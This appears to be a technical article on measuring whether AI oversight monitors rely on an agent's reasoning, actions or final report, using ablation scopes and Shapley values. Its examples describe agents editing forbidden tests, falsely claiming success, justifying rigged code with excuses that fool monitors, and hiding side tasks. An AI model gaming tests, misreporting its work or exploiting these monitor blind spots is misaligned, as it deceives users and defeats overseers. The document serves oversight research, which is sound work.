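# Whether monitor verdicts rest on an agent's reasoning, its actions or its final outputs

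## What a monitor reads, and what it means for its verdict to rest on one part

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, using tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. People give these agents long tasks and rarely follow every step. A monitor is another model that reads some or all of the record of that work and returns a verdict on whether the agent misbehaved. The record contains both the agent's descriptions of its work and traces of what it did. A monitor may rely on either, and a reader cannot tell which from the verdict alone.

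### One run, part by part

A user asks a coding agent to repair `parse_price`, a function that should turn the text "1,200.50" into the number 1200.5. The function stops at the comma and returns 1, so one of the project's twelve tests fails. The user also tells the agent not to change the tests. Without fixing the function, the agent opens the test file, replaces the expected 1200.5 with 1, runs the tests again and reports success.

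The run is an invention, but agents do behave this way. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, built coding tasks whose tests contradict the written specification, so that an agent can pass only by breaking the rules. In one of them Claude Sonnet 3.7 faced an assertion that two values were not the same object. The instructions forbade any change to the tests. The model inverted the assertion anyway and added a comment about how Python classes behave. (There the test was wrong, and the agent should have stopped and said so. In the `parse_price` run the test is right.)

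The full record of a run is its transcript. For `parse_price` it looks like this:

| Part | What it is | In the example | Does it betray the edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The user's request | "Fix `parse_price`. Do not change the tests." | No, but it makes the edit a violation |
| Reasoning (chain of thought, CoT) | Text the model writes for itself before it acts or answers | "The comma handling is a mess. Quicker to change what the test expects." | Yes, with the motive |
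| Actions | Steps that affect something outside the model: tool calls, commands, file edits | Run the tests; change 1200.5 to 1 in the test file; run the tests | Yes |
| Observations | What the environment returns after an action | "1 failed, 11 passed"; "file saved"; "12 passed" | No: a real repair could return the same lines |
| Final output | The answer, product or report that the agent hands over at the end | "`parse_price` now works. All 12 tests pass." | No: the first sentence is false, the second is true |

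A monitor's scope is the set of parts it reads. A CoT-only monitor reads the reasoning, an action-only monitor reads the actions, and some monitors read all messages. Most also read the task, because without it they could not tell a violation from an action the task called for.

If the agent submits its changed files along with the report, the final output also includes the edited test. Comparing the files with the originals will reveal the edit, but running the tests will not. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), a paper on rewards for coding agents, describes how running the test suite on the final state of the code can reward an agent that modified the tests. *hacktrace* (2026), on catching agents that game the measure instead of doing the task, likewise treats a passing result as insufficient evidence once the agent can manipulate the tests.

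The parts also differ in who wrote them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) point out in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* that a coding agent writes both its plan and its closing report, while the software around it records the tool calls. But an action can also contain the agent's prose. Claude Sonnet 3.7 put its excuse for the inverted assertion in a code comment inside the edit, where an action-only monitor would read it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a partial solution. The classifier that approves or blocks Claude Code's commands reads user messages and tool calls, and Anthropic removes even the short descriptions that the agent attaches to those calls.

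### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Many monitors return a suspicion score, say from 0 to 100, and the operator picks a threshold above which a run is flagged. The catch rate (true positive rate) is the share of misbehaving runs that the monitor flags. The false alarm rate (false positive rate) is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Measuring either rate requires runs already known to be misbehaving or harmless, such as the manually reviewed transcripts that METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, collected in its MALT dataset.

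Suppose a monitor gives four bad runs scores of 90, 80, 60 and 30, and five harmless runs scores of 70, 40, 20, 10 and 5. With the threshold at 50, it flags three of the four bad runs and one of the five harmless ones, so its catch rate is 75% and its false alarm rate is 20%. If the operator will tolerate fewer false alarms and raises the threshold to 75, the same monitor catches 50% of the bad runs and raises no false alarms.

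AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad run scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. The nine runs above make 20 pairs of one bad and one harmless run, and the bad run has the higher score in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and perfect separation would give 1.

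An operator has to run the monitor at a particular threshold, usually one with few false alarms. At a 1% false-alarm rate, ten thousand harmless runs a day produce a hundred alarms for someone to review. AUROC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, and it can fall even when the monitor catches more at the threshold in use. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies monitors that read a model's internal activations, reports a case in which tuning for the low-false-alarm range cut AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised the catch rate from 77.8% to 81.1% under a 10% limit on false alarms. The result was exploratory and came from test data the researchers had already inspected, and a version with a 5% limit backfired badly. It is still a counterexample to choosing monitors by AUROC alone.

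Thresholds matter just as much when comparing scopes. Anthropic's classifier has two stages that read the same input except for the closing instruction. The first stage errs towards blocking. It stops 8.5% of ordinary tool calls and misses 6.6% of a small set of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding the second, more careful stage lowers false alarms to 0.4% but raises misses to 17%. (These rates count single actions, whereas most research on monitors counts whole runs.) If the two stages had read different parts of the transcript, readers could easily have attributed the difference to the parts, so a fair comparison of scopes holds the false alarm rate fixed.

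### Four questions about a part

Saying that a verdict "rests on" an agent's reasoning or actions can mean any of four things. One is about the transcript, and the other three are about the monitor. Researchers test those three by showing the monitor one part of the transcript alone, removing that part or replacing it.

**Does the part contain evidence?** No particular monitor comes into this. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, give it an exact form for reasoning. Let $X$ be the prompt, $Z$ the reasoning, $O$ the output and $Y$ the property of interest, for instance whether the output cheats the tests. The conditional mutual information $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ measures how much the reasoning reveals about $Y$ to someone who already knows the prompt. Let $\delta$ be the accuracy that the best possible monitor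 gains from reading the reasoning as well as the prompt. Then

$$0 \le \delta \le \sqrt{2\,I(Y;Z\mid X)}.$$

If the reasoning holds no information about the cheating, no monitor can gain anything from it, however capable. The amount of information in the reasoning sets only an upper limit on what a monitor can gain, and a real monitor may gain far less.

Reasoning can also reveal a lot about the output without helping a monitor catch the cheat. The same paper splits the information that reasoning gives about the output into what it reveals about $Y$ and what it adds for someone who already knows $Y$. Suppose an agent deliberates at length over the layout of the test file, then changes the expected value without mentioning it in its reasoning. That reasoning predicts much of the output but may reveal nothing about the cheating.

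A part **suffices for detection** if a particular monitor, given the task and that part but not the rest of the run, catches the misbehaviour at a tolerable false alarm rate. The final report in the `parse_price` run does not suffice, because honest runs end with the same two sentences. The reasoning ought to suffice, but that depends on the monitor. Anwar and colleagues give two reasons why a real monitor falls short. One is an information gap, where the monitor might read "quicker to change what the test expects" and fail to work out that the agent is about to edit the test file. The other is an elicitation error, where the monitor might work that out but regard editing tests as normal practice. They expect elicitation errors to dominate for current models, which have little ability to hide messages in innocent-looking reasoning.

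Removing part of a transcript tests whether a monitor needs that part to detect misbehavior. In the `parse_price` transcript, the reasoning contains the plan and the actions contain the edit, and a competent monitor can detect the misbehavior from either one. A catch rate that stays flat after one is removed therefore does not show that the monitor ignored that part when it was present.

The task, by contrast, is necessary for a verdict but far from enough on its own. Without the instruction not to change the tests, editing a test file is ordinary work. Anthropic ran into this problem when it tried a classifier that read only tool calls. That version missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

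How much a monitor needs the reasoning also depends on the agent. When METR (2026) gave monitors access to GPT-5's reasoning, catch rates rose by over 50 percentage points, but the effect was much smaller for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller effect could be because monitors already caught Claude Sonnet 4.5 very often without its reasoning, or because METR had only summaries of that reasoning to give them.

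One way to test which part a verdict rests on is to make the parts conflict. Suppose the agent's edit to the test stays the same, but its reasoning is changed to "The specification gives 1 for this input, so the test has a typo. I'll correct it," when the specification gives no such value. A monitor that still flags the run is relying on the action and the task, while one that now clears it is relying on the agent's explanation. Both would have flagged the original run, so scores on runs like that one can't distinguish them. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) contains a real example from web browsing, in which a model acting as judge reversed a correct verdict after researchers rewrote the reasoning to claim that the agent had picked 30 March, although the record still showed it clicking on 31 March.

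### What depends on the answer

A monitor that relies on the agent's own account is only as reliable as that account, and closing reports are often inaccurate or incomplete. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) checked 435 reports from real development sessions against the records of the work. In 162 of them (37.24%), at least one claim contradicted the records or went beyond what they supported. Using the same collection of sessions, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that a report mentioned about one action in eleven. Summaries normally leave things out, so that figure isn't evidence of dishonesty, but a monitor that reads only the report has little chance of learning about a single edit to a test file.

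An operator also cannot discount all agents' reports by the same amount, because some agents' reports are more reliable than others'. *CURA* (2026), which proposes alarms for agents that operate a computer, compared two agents' claims to have finished their tasks. The stronger agent's claims were right 80.7% of the time and the weaker agent's 44.9%. The weaker agent admitted failure 142 times, while the stronger one never did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar spread in review tasks. Agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of those incomplete runs ended in a report that claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

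Explanations given during the work carry the same risk. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 had to stop database code from relying on outdated option names, but a rigged test required the value under the old name. The agent wrote code that gave the old name priority and called this backward compatibility. The monitor, Claude Opus 4, accepted the justification, although the code contradicted the task. One case cannot show whether the explanation changed the verdict or whether the monitor would have missed the contradiction anyway.

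Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its classifier for this reason, so that the classifier will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said". This choice now affects many users, because new sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have started in this mode since August, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository is public and whether it holds unsaved work, but these are facts about the environment and do not come from the agent's account. The classifier would still miss the `parse_price` edit, because it is designed to stop dangerous commands and file edits inside the project folder bypass it.

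Reading only the actions can also mislead a monitor. Suppose the agent leaves the test alone, thinks "the test only ever tries 1,200.50, so I'll handle that one string", and adds a short table of "known formats" to the function. Someone reading only the code might take this for a clumsy but sincere repair, but the reasoning shows that the agent meant only to pass the test. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, note that misbehaving models often state such intentions outright, with phrases like "Let's hack". *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) found that access to reasoning helped in similar cases, where the agent revealed a hidden side task in its reasoning but left no matching evidence in its tool calls.

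A monitor's job determines how much it needs to know about an agent's intent. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: excess zeal, an honest mistake, hostile instructions planted in something it read, and a goal of its own. The remedy in every case is to block the action, so a classifier that only blocks actions doesn't need the motive, but a monitor that judges whether the agent misbehaved does. An agent that changes 1200.5 to 1 may have misread the specification, or it may be deceiving its user to hide a failure, and the edit is identical either way. The difference may appear only in the agent's reasoning, which is weaker evidence of innocence than of guilt. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require a model to think in writing, its reasoning can look benign while the harmful part happens in its internal activations.

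## How to split a transcript and test each part

To find out which parts of a transcript a monitor can use, a tester shows it different selections from the same transcripts and compares how many misbehaving runs it catches. Studying the quality of the reasoning is no substitute. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) treats the monitor's detection rate as the bottom line, because a model can do well on every measure of reasoning quality and still evade monitors. Given transcripts that the tester already knows to be misbehaving or harmless, the procedure is:

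1. Label every piece of text in each transcript as task, reasoning, action, observation or final output.
2. Choose the scopes. A single-part test shows the monitor the task and one part. A removal test shows it everything except one part. With three parts, these tests plus the task alone and the full transcript make eight scopes.
3. Adapt the monitor's prompt to each scope, changing only the description of what it will read.
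4. Run every scope on the same transcripts, with the same monitor and settings.
5. Give each scope its own threshold, so that all of them have the same false alarm rate.
6. Compare the catch rates, and put an interval around each difference by resampling whole tasks.

Most of the trouble is in the first and third steps, where a choice that looks clerical can change which part seems to matter.

### Drawing the boundaries

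Reasoning is easy to mark when the model keeps it separate. The models in *Behavior Cue Reasoning* (2026), for example, enclose theirs in "think" tags. But agents also write short messages between tool calls, such as "I'll look at the tests next", and researchers disagree about where these belong. Anthropic removes them from its classifier's input, along with all tool outputs. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a paper on detecting sabotage, uses a monitor prompt that groups the agent's messages, tool calls and tool results together as "the agent's actions". If the agent repairing `parse_price` wrote "I'll adjust the expected value" just before editing the test, the *Telling FIBS* monitor would read that sentence and Anthropic's classifier would not. If an agent has no separate reasoning, these messages may be its only reasoning.

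Observations are harder to place, because they often repeat the action. Many file editors return the changed lines after an edit. A tester who deletes the edit command but keeps the returned lines leaves the evidence in the transcript, and will wrongly conclude that the monitor didn't need the actions. A command like `python fix.py` poses the opposite problem, because only the observation shows what the script did.

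An observation can also contain something alarming that the agent had no part in. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on prompt injection, an attack that hides a malicious instruction in something a tool returns. The agent obeyed the instruction in the harmful runs, while in the harmless ones it read the same instruction, refused, and finished the user's task. Monitors that judged the content of the conversation scored an AUROC of 0.52, barely above chance, while monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.99. If a tester counts observations as actions, a monitor that reacts to the injected instruction could appear to be reacting to what the agent did.

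The cleanest solution is to make observations a fourth part, which doubles the number of scopes to sixteen. Keeping each observation with the action that produced it, in a single part called "actions and their results", leaves the number at eight.

The term "action-only" often covers both the tool calls and the final output. The messages in *Telling FIBS*, for example, would normally include the agent's closing report. When a monitor reads both, a reader can't tell from its catch rate which of them it used. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) use "action" for the model's final response to a question, with no tool calls, so a result from their action-only monitor is evidence about final outputs.

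### When one part repeats another

Even with clean boundaries, the same evidence can appear in several parts. An agent may write "replace `assert parse_price(text) == 1200.5` with `== 1`" in its reasoning and then make that edit. A monitor that sees only the reasoning may have needed just this description of the edit to flag the run. The single-part test shows that the reasoning was sufficient, but not that the motive or deliberation in it mattered.

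A tester can check whether the monitor relies on actions quoted in the reasoning by running it on the reasoning alone twice, once as written and once with quoted commands and code masked. A large drop in performance would suggest that it does. Code comments and commit messages in the actions also need masking, since they can contain reasoning.

Final outputs vary widely in how much of the reasoning they repeat. Wang and colleagues gave small open models questions with hints and had a monitor judge whether the hint had visibly driven each answer. Their score compares how often the monitor judged that it had with the smallest share of successes that the hint must have caused. On legal questions, where the hint was a decisive piece of evidence, one model scored 95.6 out of 100 when the monitor read only the final response and 99.8 when it read only the reasoning. On logic puzzles, where the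 hint was the user's guess at the solution, the same two scores were 1.1 and 73.2. The legal answers included explanations that cited the evidence, but a bare puzzle solution has no room to mention the guess.

When the researchers also told the model to conceal the hint, the score for final responses to the legal questions fell to 49.6, but the score for the reasoning stayed at 92.8. So how useful the final output appears depends heavily on what the agent was asked to write. Pramod and colleagues instructed the model that completed their injection runs never to mention the malicious task afterwards, so a test of final outputs on those runs would largely measure how well the model followed that instruction.

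Artificial transcripts can contain extra clues that real ones lack. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs of a simulated customer-support agent. In 75 of these runs, the agent refunded the full order total, but the original closing message still gave the smaller amount it should have refunded. A judge that read the whole transcript could notice the mismatch. When a model drove the agent, all 20 of its refund replies gave the amount it had actually refunded, so this clue disappeared.

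Some providers release only a summary of the reasoning. Li, Ma and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) that a summary can drop the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a monitor would use to judge confidence, and can add coherence or claims that weren't in the original. They didn't measure this, and their experiments use raw reasoning, but the possibility is a good reason to label summarised reasoning separately from raw reasoning. If a tester compares one agent's summaries with another agent's raw reasoning, a difference in verdicts could come from the agents or from the summarising. When an agent's raw reasoning is available, a tester can summarise it and run the monitor on both versions.

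### What to tell the monitor

A monitor that receives only part of a transcript may treat the missing part as evidence. If it received only the reasoning from the `parse_price` run, it would see a plan to change the test but no change. Unless the prompt explains that the tester removed the actions, the monitor could reasonably conclude that the agent had abandoned the plan. A monitor that receives only the actions might instead interpret the missing explanation as concealment.

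Existing prompts handle this differently. When a judge saw only the request and the reply, Mohammadi told it that unseen steps were not evidence of a failure. The prompt in *Telling FIBS* includes a warning that the transcript may be incomplete because the agent is still working, which is different from a tester having removed part of it. Wang and colleagues used the same wording for both single-part scopes, so the prompt for each monitor describes a solution "including its reasoning and predicted final answer" but supplies only one part. Their main text also describes the action-only monitor as reading the reasoning, although the printed prompt inserts only the response.

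A sensible default is to tell the monitor, in one sentence worded the same way for every scope, which parts it will see and that the tester withheld the rest. Running a sample with and without that sentence would show how much it affects the verdicts.

The rest of the instructions should stay fixed, because what a monitor is told to do can matter nearly as much as what it reads. Mohammadi tested every combination of two views (the reply only, or every step) and two instructions (judge the reply, or check each step), using the same 14-billion-parameter model throughout. The score was the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share flagged among the clean runs they came from. For faults that left the reply unchanged, the judge scored 1.00 when it was given every step and told to check each one, but 0.69 when it was given the same steps and told to judge the reply. With the second instruction,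 it still caught every refund made for the wrong amount or without the required eligibility check, but missed most cases where the agent had called the wrong tool. If the test had only changed the view and the instruction together, the whole difference in score would have seemed to come from the view.

Extra information about the task can also make one part of a transcript look more useful. Wang and colleagues' monitors receive the correct answer to each question. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, measured the effect of this help on eight monitors, using 237 worked solutions to hard physics questions. Giving the monitors the correct answer raised their mean balanced accuracy (the average of the catch rate and the share of sound solutions they cleared) from 0.637 to 0.796. Their catch rate rose by 30 points on solutions with a wrong final answer, but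 there was no evidence of a gain on solutions that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. A monitor that has the correct answer can compare it with the agent's, which makes the final output look far more useful than it would be in deployment, where nobody has the answer yet.

### Running and scoring the scopes

The tester should run all the scopes in one session. Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later with the same prompts and transcripts, but on a newer version of the model-serving software. Its catch rates on faults that left the reply unchanged fell from 34–76% to 20–26%. If the tester had run different scopes two months apart, this drift would have looked like an effect of the scope.

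The comparison must also use the same transcripts for every scope after excluding failed verdicts. Monitors sometimes run out of space or return an unreadable verdict, and they may do so more often on long inputs. If each scope excluded only its own failures, the broader scopes could be left with an easier set of runs because the long ones had dropped out. Yeadon and colleagues avoided this by comparing catch rates only on solutions for which a monitor had returned a valid verdict in every condition.

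Mohammadi's judge also shows why catch rates should be measured at a fixed false alarm rate. For those faults, the request and reply were the same as in the clean run, so the judge had nothing to detect. It still caught up to 76% of them, only because it tended to flag certain kinds of reply. One of Yeadon and colleagues' monitors would have ranked first on catch rate alone, with 97.2% of flawed solutions caught, but it flagged 94.5% of all solutions.

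Each scope needs its own threshold because the scores are not comparable. A score of 70 may be routine when the monitor has read only a closing report but rare when it has read everything. The tester sets each threshold so that, say, 5% of harmless runs trigger an alarm, ideally using runs that are not used for the final figures. With only 100 harmless runs, five of them determine the threshold, and one odd run can move it. Some monitors return only a yes or no, so there is no threshold to adjust. The tester then has to report both error rates, or pair each misbehaving run with a harmless one as Mohammadi did.

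Length complicates the comparison too. Wang and colleagues' models wrote between a few hundred and about ten thousand tokens, depending on the task, so removing the reasoning can remove most of the text. A monitor might then do better because it has less to read, or worse because it has lost important evidence. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, changes in reasoning length did not correlate significantly with changes in the monitorability score, but that result is based on 32 comparisons. Comparing scopes separately on short and long transcripts partly controls for length.

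Longer runs are more likely to cause a false alarm when a monitor judges one step at a time and flags the run if any step looks bad. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless run of 50 steps has a chance of $1-0.99^{50}$, or nearly 40%, of being flagged. The tester therefore needs to set a fixed false alarm rate for whole runs.

Finally, runs of the same task are not independent. They share the task's difficulty and often a way to cheat, so a tester learns much less from twenty runs of one task than from single runs of twenty tasks. Yeadon and colleagues had three solutions to each of 79 questions. They drew 79 questions at random with replacement, kept all the solutions to each question drawn, recalculated the result, and repeated this 2,000 times. They took the middle 95% of the results as their interval. A tester can compare two scopes better by recalculating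 the difference between their catch rates on each draw than by computing a separate interval for each scope.

### An invented example with eight scopes

The following numbers are invented. A tester has 100 misbehaving runs and a set of harmless runs of the same tasks. R stands for reasoning, A for actions and their observations, and O for the final output. Every scope includes the task, and every threshold gives a 5% false alarm rate.

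| What the monitor reads besides the task | Catch rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 5% |
| R | 60% |
| A | 40% |
| O | 15% |
| R + A | 70% |
| R + O | 62% |
| A + O | 45% |
| R + A + O | 72% |

The task alone gives 5% because the misbehaving and harmless runs share their tasks. A monitor that sees only the task can't distinguish them, so it flags both at the same rate. A much higher figure would suggest that the bad runs came from recognisably different tasks, and that this difference was raising the figures for every other scope too.

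In the single-part tests, adding R to the task alone raises the result by 55 points, adding A raises it by 35 and adding O raises it by 10. These gains sum to 100 points, but the full transcript adds only 67. In the removal tests, taking R out of the full transcript lowers the result by 27 points, taking A out lowers it by 10 and taking O out lowers it by 2, for a total of only 39.

Overlap explains both mismatches. Assume for simplicity that the full monitor catches exactly the runs that at least one of the R and A + O monitors catches. R catches 60 and A + O catches 45, a total of 105, but the full monitor catches only 72, so 33 runs must be caught by both. Only R catches another 27, and only A + O catches the other 12. Removing R loses just the 27, because A + O still catches the 33. The task alone would have flagged five of those 33, which leaves an overlap of 28 points. This is the difference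 between the 55 points that R adds by itself and the 27 lost by removing it.

A monitor can get more from reasoning than the 27-point drop from removing it suggests. But the 55-point gain from reasoning alone overstates how much reasoning contributes when the monitor also sees the actions.

### Dividing the credit with the Shapley value

The Shapley value, which comes from game theory, settles on a figure between these extremes. It imagines adding the parts one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each part adds when its turn comes. Three parts can arrive in six orders:

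| Order | R adds | A adds | O adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, A, O | 55 | 10 | 2 |
| R, O, A | 55 | 10 | 2 |
| A, R, O | 30 | 35 | 2 |
| A, O, R | 27 | 35 | 5 |
| O, R, A | 47 | 10 | 10 |
| O, A, R | 27 | 30 | 10 |
| Average | 40.2 | 21.7 | 5.2 |

In the third row, for example, adding A raises the catch rate from 5 to 40, adding R raises it to 70, and adding O raises it to 72. Every row sums to 67, the total gain over the task alone, so the averages also sum to 67, apart from rounding.

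A formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ parts, and let $v(S)$ be the catch rate when the monitor reads the task and the parts in $S$. The Shapley value of part $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

With three parts, the gain from coming first and the gain from coming last each have a weight of 1/3, and the two middle cases have a weight of 1/6 each:

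$$\phi_R=\tfrac13(60-5)+\tfrac16(70-40)+\tfrac16(62-15)+\tfrac13(72-45)\approx 40.2$$

$$\phi_A=\tfrac13(40-5)+\tfrac16(70-60)+\tfrac16(45-15)+\tfrac13(72-62)\approx 21.7$$

$$\phi_O=\tfrac13(15-5)+\tfrac16(62-60)+\tfrac16(45-40)+\tfrac13(72-70)\approx 5.2$$

The terms with a weight of 1/3 are the single-part and removal tests. *TracLLM* (2025), a method for finding which passages in a long context led to a model's answer, uses the same two cases in its proofs. Adding a passage first reveals its contribution if it is enough to produce the answer by itself, and adding it last reveals its contribution if the answer requires it.

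The method gives equal credit to two parts that add the same amount in every combination, and no credit to a part that never changes the result. *llmSHAP* (2025) examines these attractive properties for language models. It also notes that an empty input is still a valid input to a language model, so the starting point has its own value. The example therefore measures the 5% for the task alone instead of assuming zero.

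Running all eight combinations is feasible. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) ran every combination of three instruction components to see which made models call tools. Adding one component reduced tool calls in six of the seven models but increased them by 13.6 points in Mistral-7B, which is a reason to calculate the values for each monitor before averaging them. The number of combinations doubles with every extra part, so testing them all is impractical if the transcript is split into sentences. *SalaMAnder* (2025), which applies the Shapley value to mathematical reasoning, groups tokens into whole expressions for this reason.

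The values depend on how the tester groups the parts, though. If the tester merges tool calls with the final output, as many action-only monitors do, only four of the eight scopes remain. The reasoning's value is then $\tfrac12(55+27)=41$ points and the merged part's is $\tfrac12(40+12)=26$. These are close to the earlier figures, but the tester can no longer tell that the actions account for most of the 26.

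### What the eight catch rates leave open

A single Shapley value doesn't show how much a part overlaps with the others. A part that added 40.2 points in every order would have the same value as R, but removing it would lower the catch rate by 40.2 points, whereas removing R lowers it by 27. The eight catch rates are therefore worth publishing alongside the averages. Small differences between them should be reported with intervals, because the 2 points that O adds to R + A amount to two runs out of a hundred.

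A part of the transcript can also have a negative Shapley value, even if it contains real evidence, because it may distract the monitor and lower the catch rate. Pramod and colleagues mention earlier work in which monitors often did better when shown less.

A more basic limitation is that each scope gives the monitor a different input, with its own prompt and threshold. The 45% for A + O shows how well a monitor does without the reasoning. When given the reasoning as well, the same monitor may make little or no use of the actions, and the 45% would still be correct. For the same reason, a value of 40.2 for R does not mean that 40.2 points' worth of the full monitor's verdicts rest on the reasoning.

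Two monitors may differ only in whether they accept an agent's excuse for a forbidden edit. If no run in the sample contains such an excuse, they will have the same eight catch rates and therefore the same Shapley values. A replacement test is needed to tell them apart, because it changes the agent's explanation but keeps the edit the same.

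## How to establish what the agent did, so that a monitor can be scored

To compare monitors that read different parts of a transcript, the tester must already know which runs were bad. Usually a person or another model reads the transcripts and labels them. If they label a run from only one part of its transcript, monitors that read the same part have an advantage.

### Labels that favour one scope

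Suppose 200 agents attempt the `parse_price` repair and 100 of them edit the test. Sixty of those mention the edit in their reasoning and 40 don't. A tester who labels the runs from their reasoning finds 60 bad ones. By those labels, a monitor that reads the reasoning can catch all 60 without a false alarm, but a monitor that reads the actions and flags every edit seems to raise 40 false alarms. If the tester instead labels the runs by comparing the test files before and after each run, the same verdicts give the action monitor a perfect score, and the reasoning monitor catches only 60% of the bad runs.

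Comparing files is the better method here, but it misses an agent that games the test with a table of "known formats", because the test file hasn't changed. The run counts as harmless, so if a monitor reads the agent's admission in its reasoning and flags the run, that correct flag is scored as a false alarm.

Current datasets label some behaviours from the agent's final output and others from its reasoning. *OwlSight* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trains a monitor on eleven categories of behaviour. It labels a behaviour from the final output if that alone can show whether the behaviour occurred, and otherwise from the full reasoning. Sabotage belongs to the second group because an agent may take concrete steps towards it and fail, leaving no sign of the attempt in the output. That's sensible, but the monitors also read the reasoning. Sabotage that an agent never mentions in its reasoning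 would count as harmless, so the sabotage scores can't show how much of it a reasoning monitor misses.

Li and colleagues had the opposite problem. They gave a model factual questions and added a claim that an expert endorsed a wrong option. For one test, they selected 11 cases in which the model switched to the wrong option and 11 in which it kept the correct one. A monitor that read the question, the reasoning, the model's answer and the correct answer classified all 22 cases correctly. The researchers point out that a rule that only checks whether the final answer is right would do the same. A removal test on these cases would show that the monitor doesn't need the reasoning, but only because of how the cases were chosen.

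Some kinds of misbehaviour can't be labelled from the agent's reasoning, actions or final output alone. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) asked a small model to repair code whose tests contradicted each other. Labels based only on the recorded actions counted nine runs as false claims of success. In all nine, the agent had edited the contradictory test and disclosed the edit in its report, for instance by describing it as a typo fix. The actions show that the agent edited a test, but whether it deceived the user also depends on what it told them. Under the action-based labels, a monitor that read those reports and found no deception would have been marked wrong nine times.

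Human labels don't remove the problem, because people read the same transcripts. When Li and colleagues had two people judge a model's analyses of security flaws, the two agreed moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.56, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). Li and colleagues also argue that agreement with human labels can't certify a monitor that may be better than humans at the task. Someone would have to check the facts another way, for example by running the exploit described in an analysis to see whether it works.

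Ghosh's later experiments use this kind of check. After the agent's sandbox stops, the host machine copies the agent's files and runs hidden tests on them in fresh containers. The agent can't alter the test results, and the tester can keep them out of every monitor's input. The tests can show that the code is wrong, but not why the agent wrote it.

### Adding a hint and measuring its effect

A model that repeats a user's mistake may be deferring to the user, or it may not know that the user is wrong. Yan and colleagues note that telling these apart takes a carefully designed experiment. Testers usually add a hint to the prompt, such as "my guess is B", and run the question many times with and without it. If the model picks B more often with the hint, the hint caused the increase. The testers then ask a monitor whether the model attributes its answer to the hint in each hinted run. The evidence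 that the hint affected the answers comes from comparing the two sets of runs, so it doesn't depend on what any one transcript contains.

Wang and colleagues give the calculation in their paper on looped models, which pass text through the same layers repeatedly. Let $X=1$ if the prompt contains the hint, $Y=1$ if the model gives the answer it points to, and $Z=1$ if the monitor attributes the answer to the hint. The total effect is the increase in how often the model gives that answer:

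$$\mathrm{TE}=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=0].$$

Dividing by the rate with the hint gives the minimum share of those answers that the hint must have caused:

$$R_{\text{effect}}=\frac{\mathrm{TE}}{\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=1]}.$$

The monitorability score compares the share that the monitor flags with this minimum, and has a cap of 1:

$$\text{score}=\min\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[Z\mid X=1,Y=1]}{R_{\text{effect}}},\,1\right).$$

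Suppose a hint raises the rate of answer B from 30% to 60%, a total effect of 0.30. In 100 hinted runs the model picks B 60 times, and at least 30 of those answers wouldn't have occurred without the hint, so the minimum share is 0.30/0.60 = 0.5. If the monitor flags 24 of the 60, or 40%, its score is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

The share is a minimum because the hint may also have steered the model away from B in some runs where it would otherwise have chosen B. In that case, the hint caused more than 30 of the 60 answers. A model may also use the hint in a run where it would have reached B anyway. A monitor that flags 45 of the 60 could therefore be right every time, so a monitor is not penalized for flagging more than the minimum.

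But that leniency makes the score a poor basis for comparing scopes. A monitor that flags all 60 runs scores 1, and so does one that flags exactly 30, even if they are the wrong 30. If showing a monitor more of the transcript simply makes it flag more runs, its score can rise without its judgement improving. The score doesn't penalise false alarms, and a penalty is hard to add because runs without the hint are poor test cases. A monitor that reads the prompt can detect that there is no hint to attribute anything to.

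The strength of the hint also affects how large a difference between scopes the score can show. One of Wang and colleagues' models solved 22% of logic puzzles without the hint and about 76% with it, which gives a minimum share of roughly 0.71 over the whole set. On safety questions its accuracy rose only from 54% to 68%, which gives a minimum share of about 0.21. (Wang and colleagues calculate the score for each question and then average, so these figures are only illustrative.) Suppose a final-output monitor flags 25% of the hinted answers and a reasoning monitor flags 70%. They would score 0.35 and 0.99 if the minimum share were 0.71, but both would score 1 if it were 0.21.

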